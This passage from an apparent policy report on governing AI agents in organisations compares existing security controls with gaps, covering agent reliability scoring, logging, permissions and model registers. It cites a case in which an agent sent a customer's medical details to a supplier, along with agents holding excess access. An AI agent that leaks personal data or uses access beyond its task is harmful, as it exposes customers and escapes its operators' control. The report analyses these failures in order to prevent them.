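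*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores before testing begins, so that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the results. It also recommends reporting measures such as rule violations and blocked attempts separately, because a single combined score could hide a few serious failures behind good performance on routine work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that agents may take different steps on different runs, which complicates compliance audits, so assessors should examine the steps as well as the result.

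### Missing controls and neglected ones

When an agent causes harm, the organisation should ask whether an existing control would have prevented the harm if staff had applied it properly. If so, the organisation has to fix how it applies that control. If not, the baseline needs another control.

| Problem | What current guidance already asks for | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has more access than its task needs | Minimum permissions | Poor application |
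| A log records only the name of each tool | Enough detail to investigate an incident | Poor application |
| Sensitive data passes through several permitted calls | Minimum permissions; human approval for sensitive actions | Partly a gap: the ISM's seven agent controls do not require tracking data between calls |
| The provider changes the model | A register of agents | A gap: the register does not have to include the model's version |
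| An authorised agent causes harm | A tested incident response plan | A gap, if the plan covers only unauthorised acts |
| An agent passes a test once and fails it later | Evidence that controls are in place | A gap: the Essential Eight sets no failure rate or number of runs for agents |

Organisations often apply the baseline controls poorly. Anthropic says that many agent tools have far more access than their tasks require and handle credentials less well than other software does. Several of the incidents described earlier also involved excessive permissions or weak containment. New controls would have done little to protect an organisation that had not applied the existing ones.

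In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among respondents to CAISI that the fundamentals of cyber security remain relevant but need adapting for agents.

The stairlift email could belong in either group. If the agent needed only an address and a part number, the organisation gave it too much of the customer's record, and applying least privilege properly would have prevented the leak. But if the agent needed the medical details to choose a suitable seat, the organisation could not have withheld them, and would have needed a rule that let the agent use them without sending them to the supplier.
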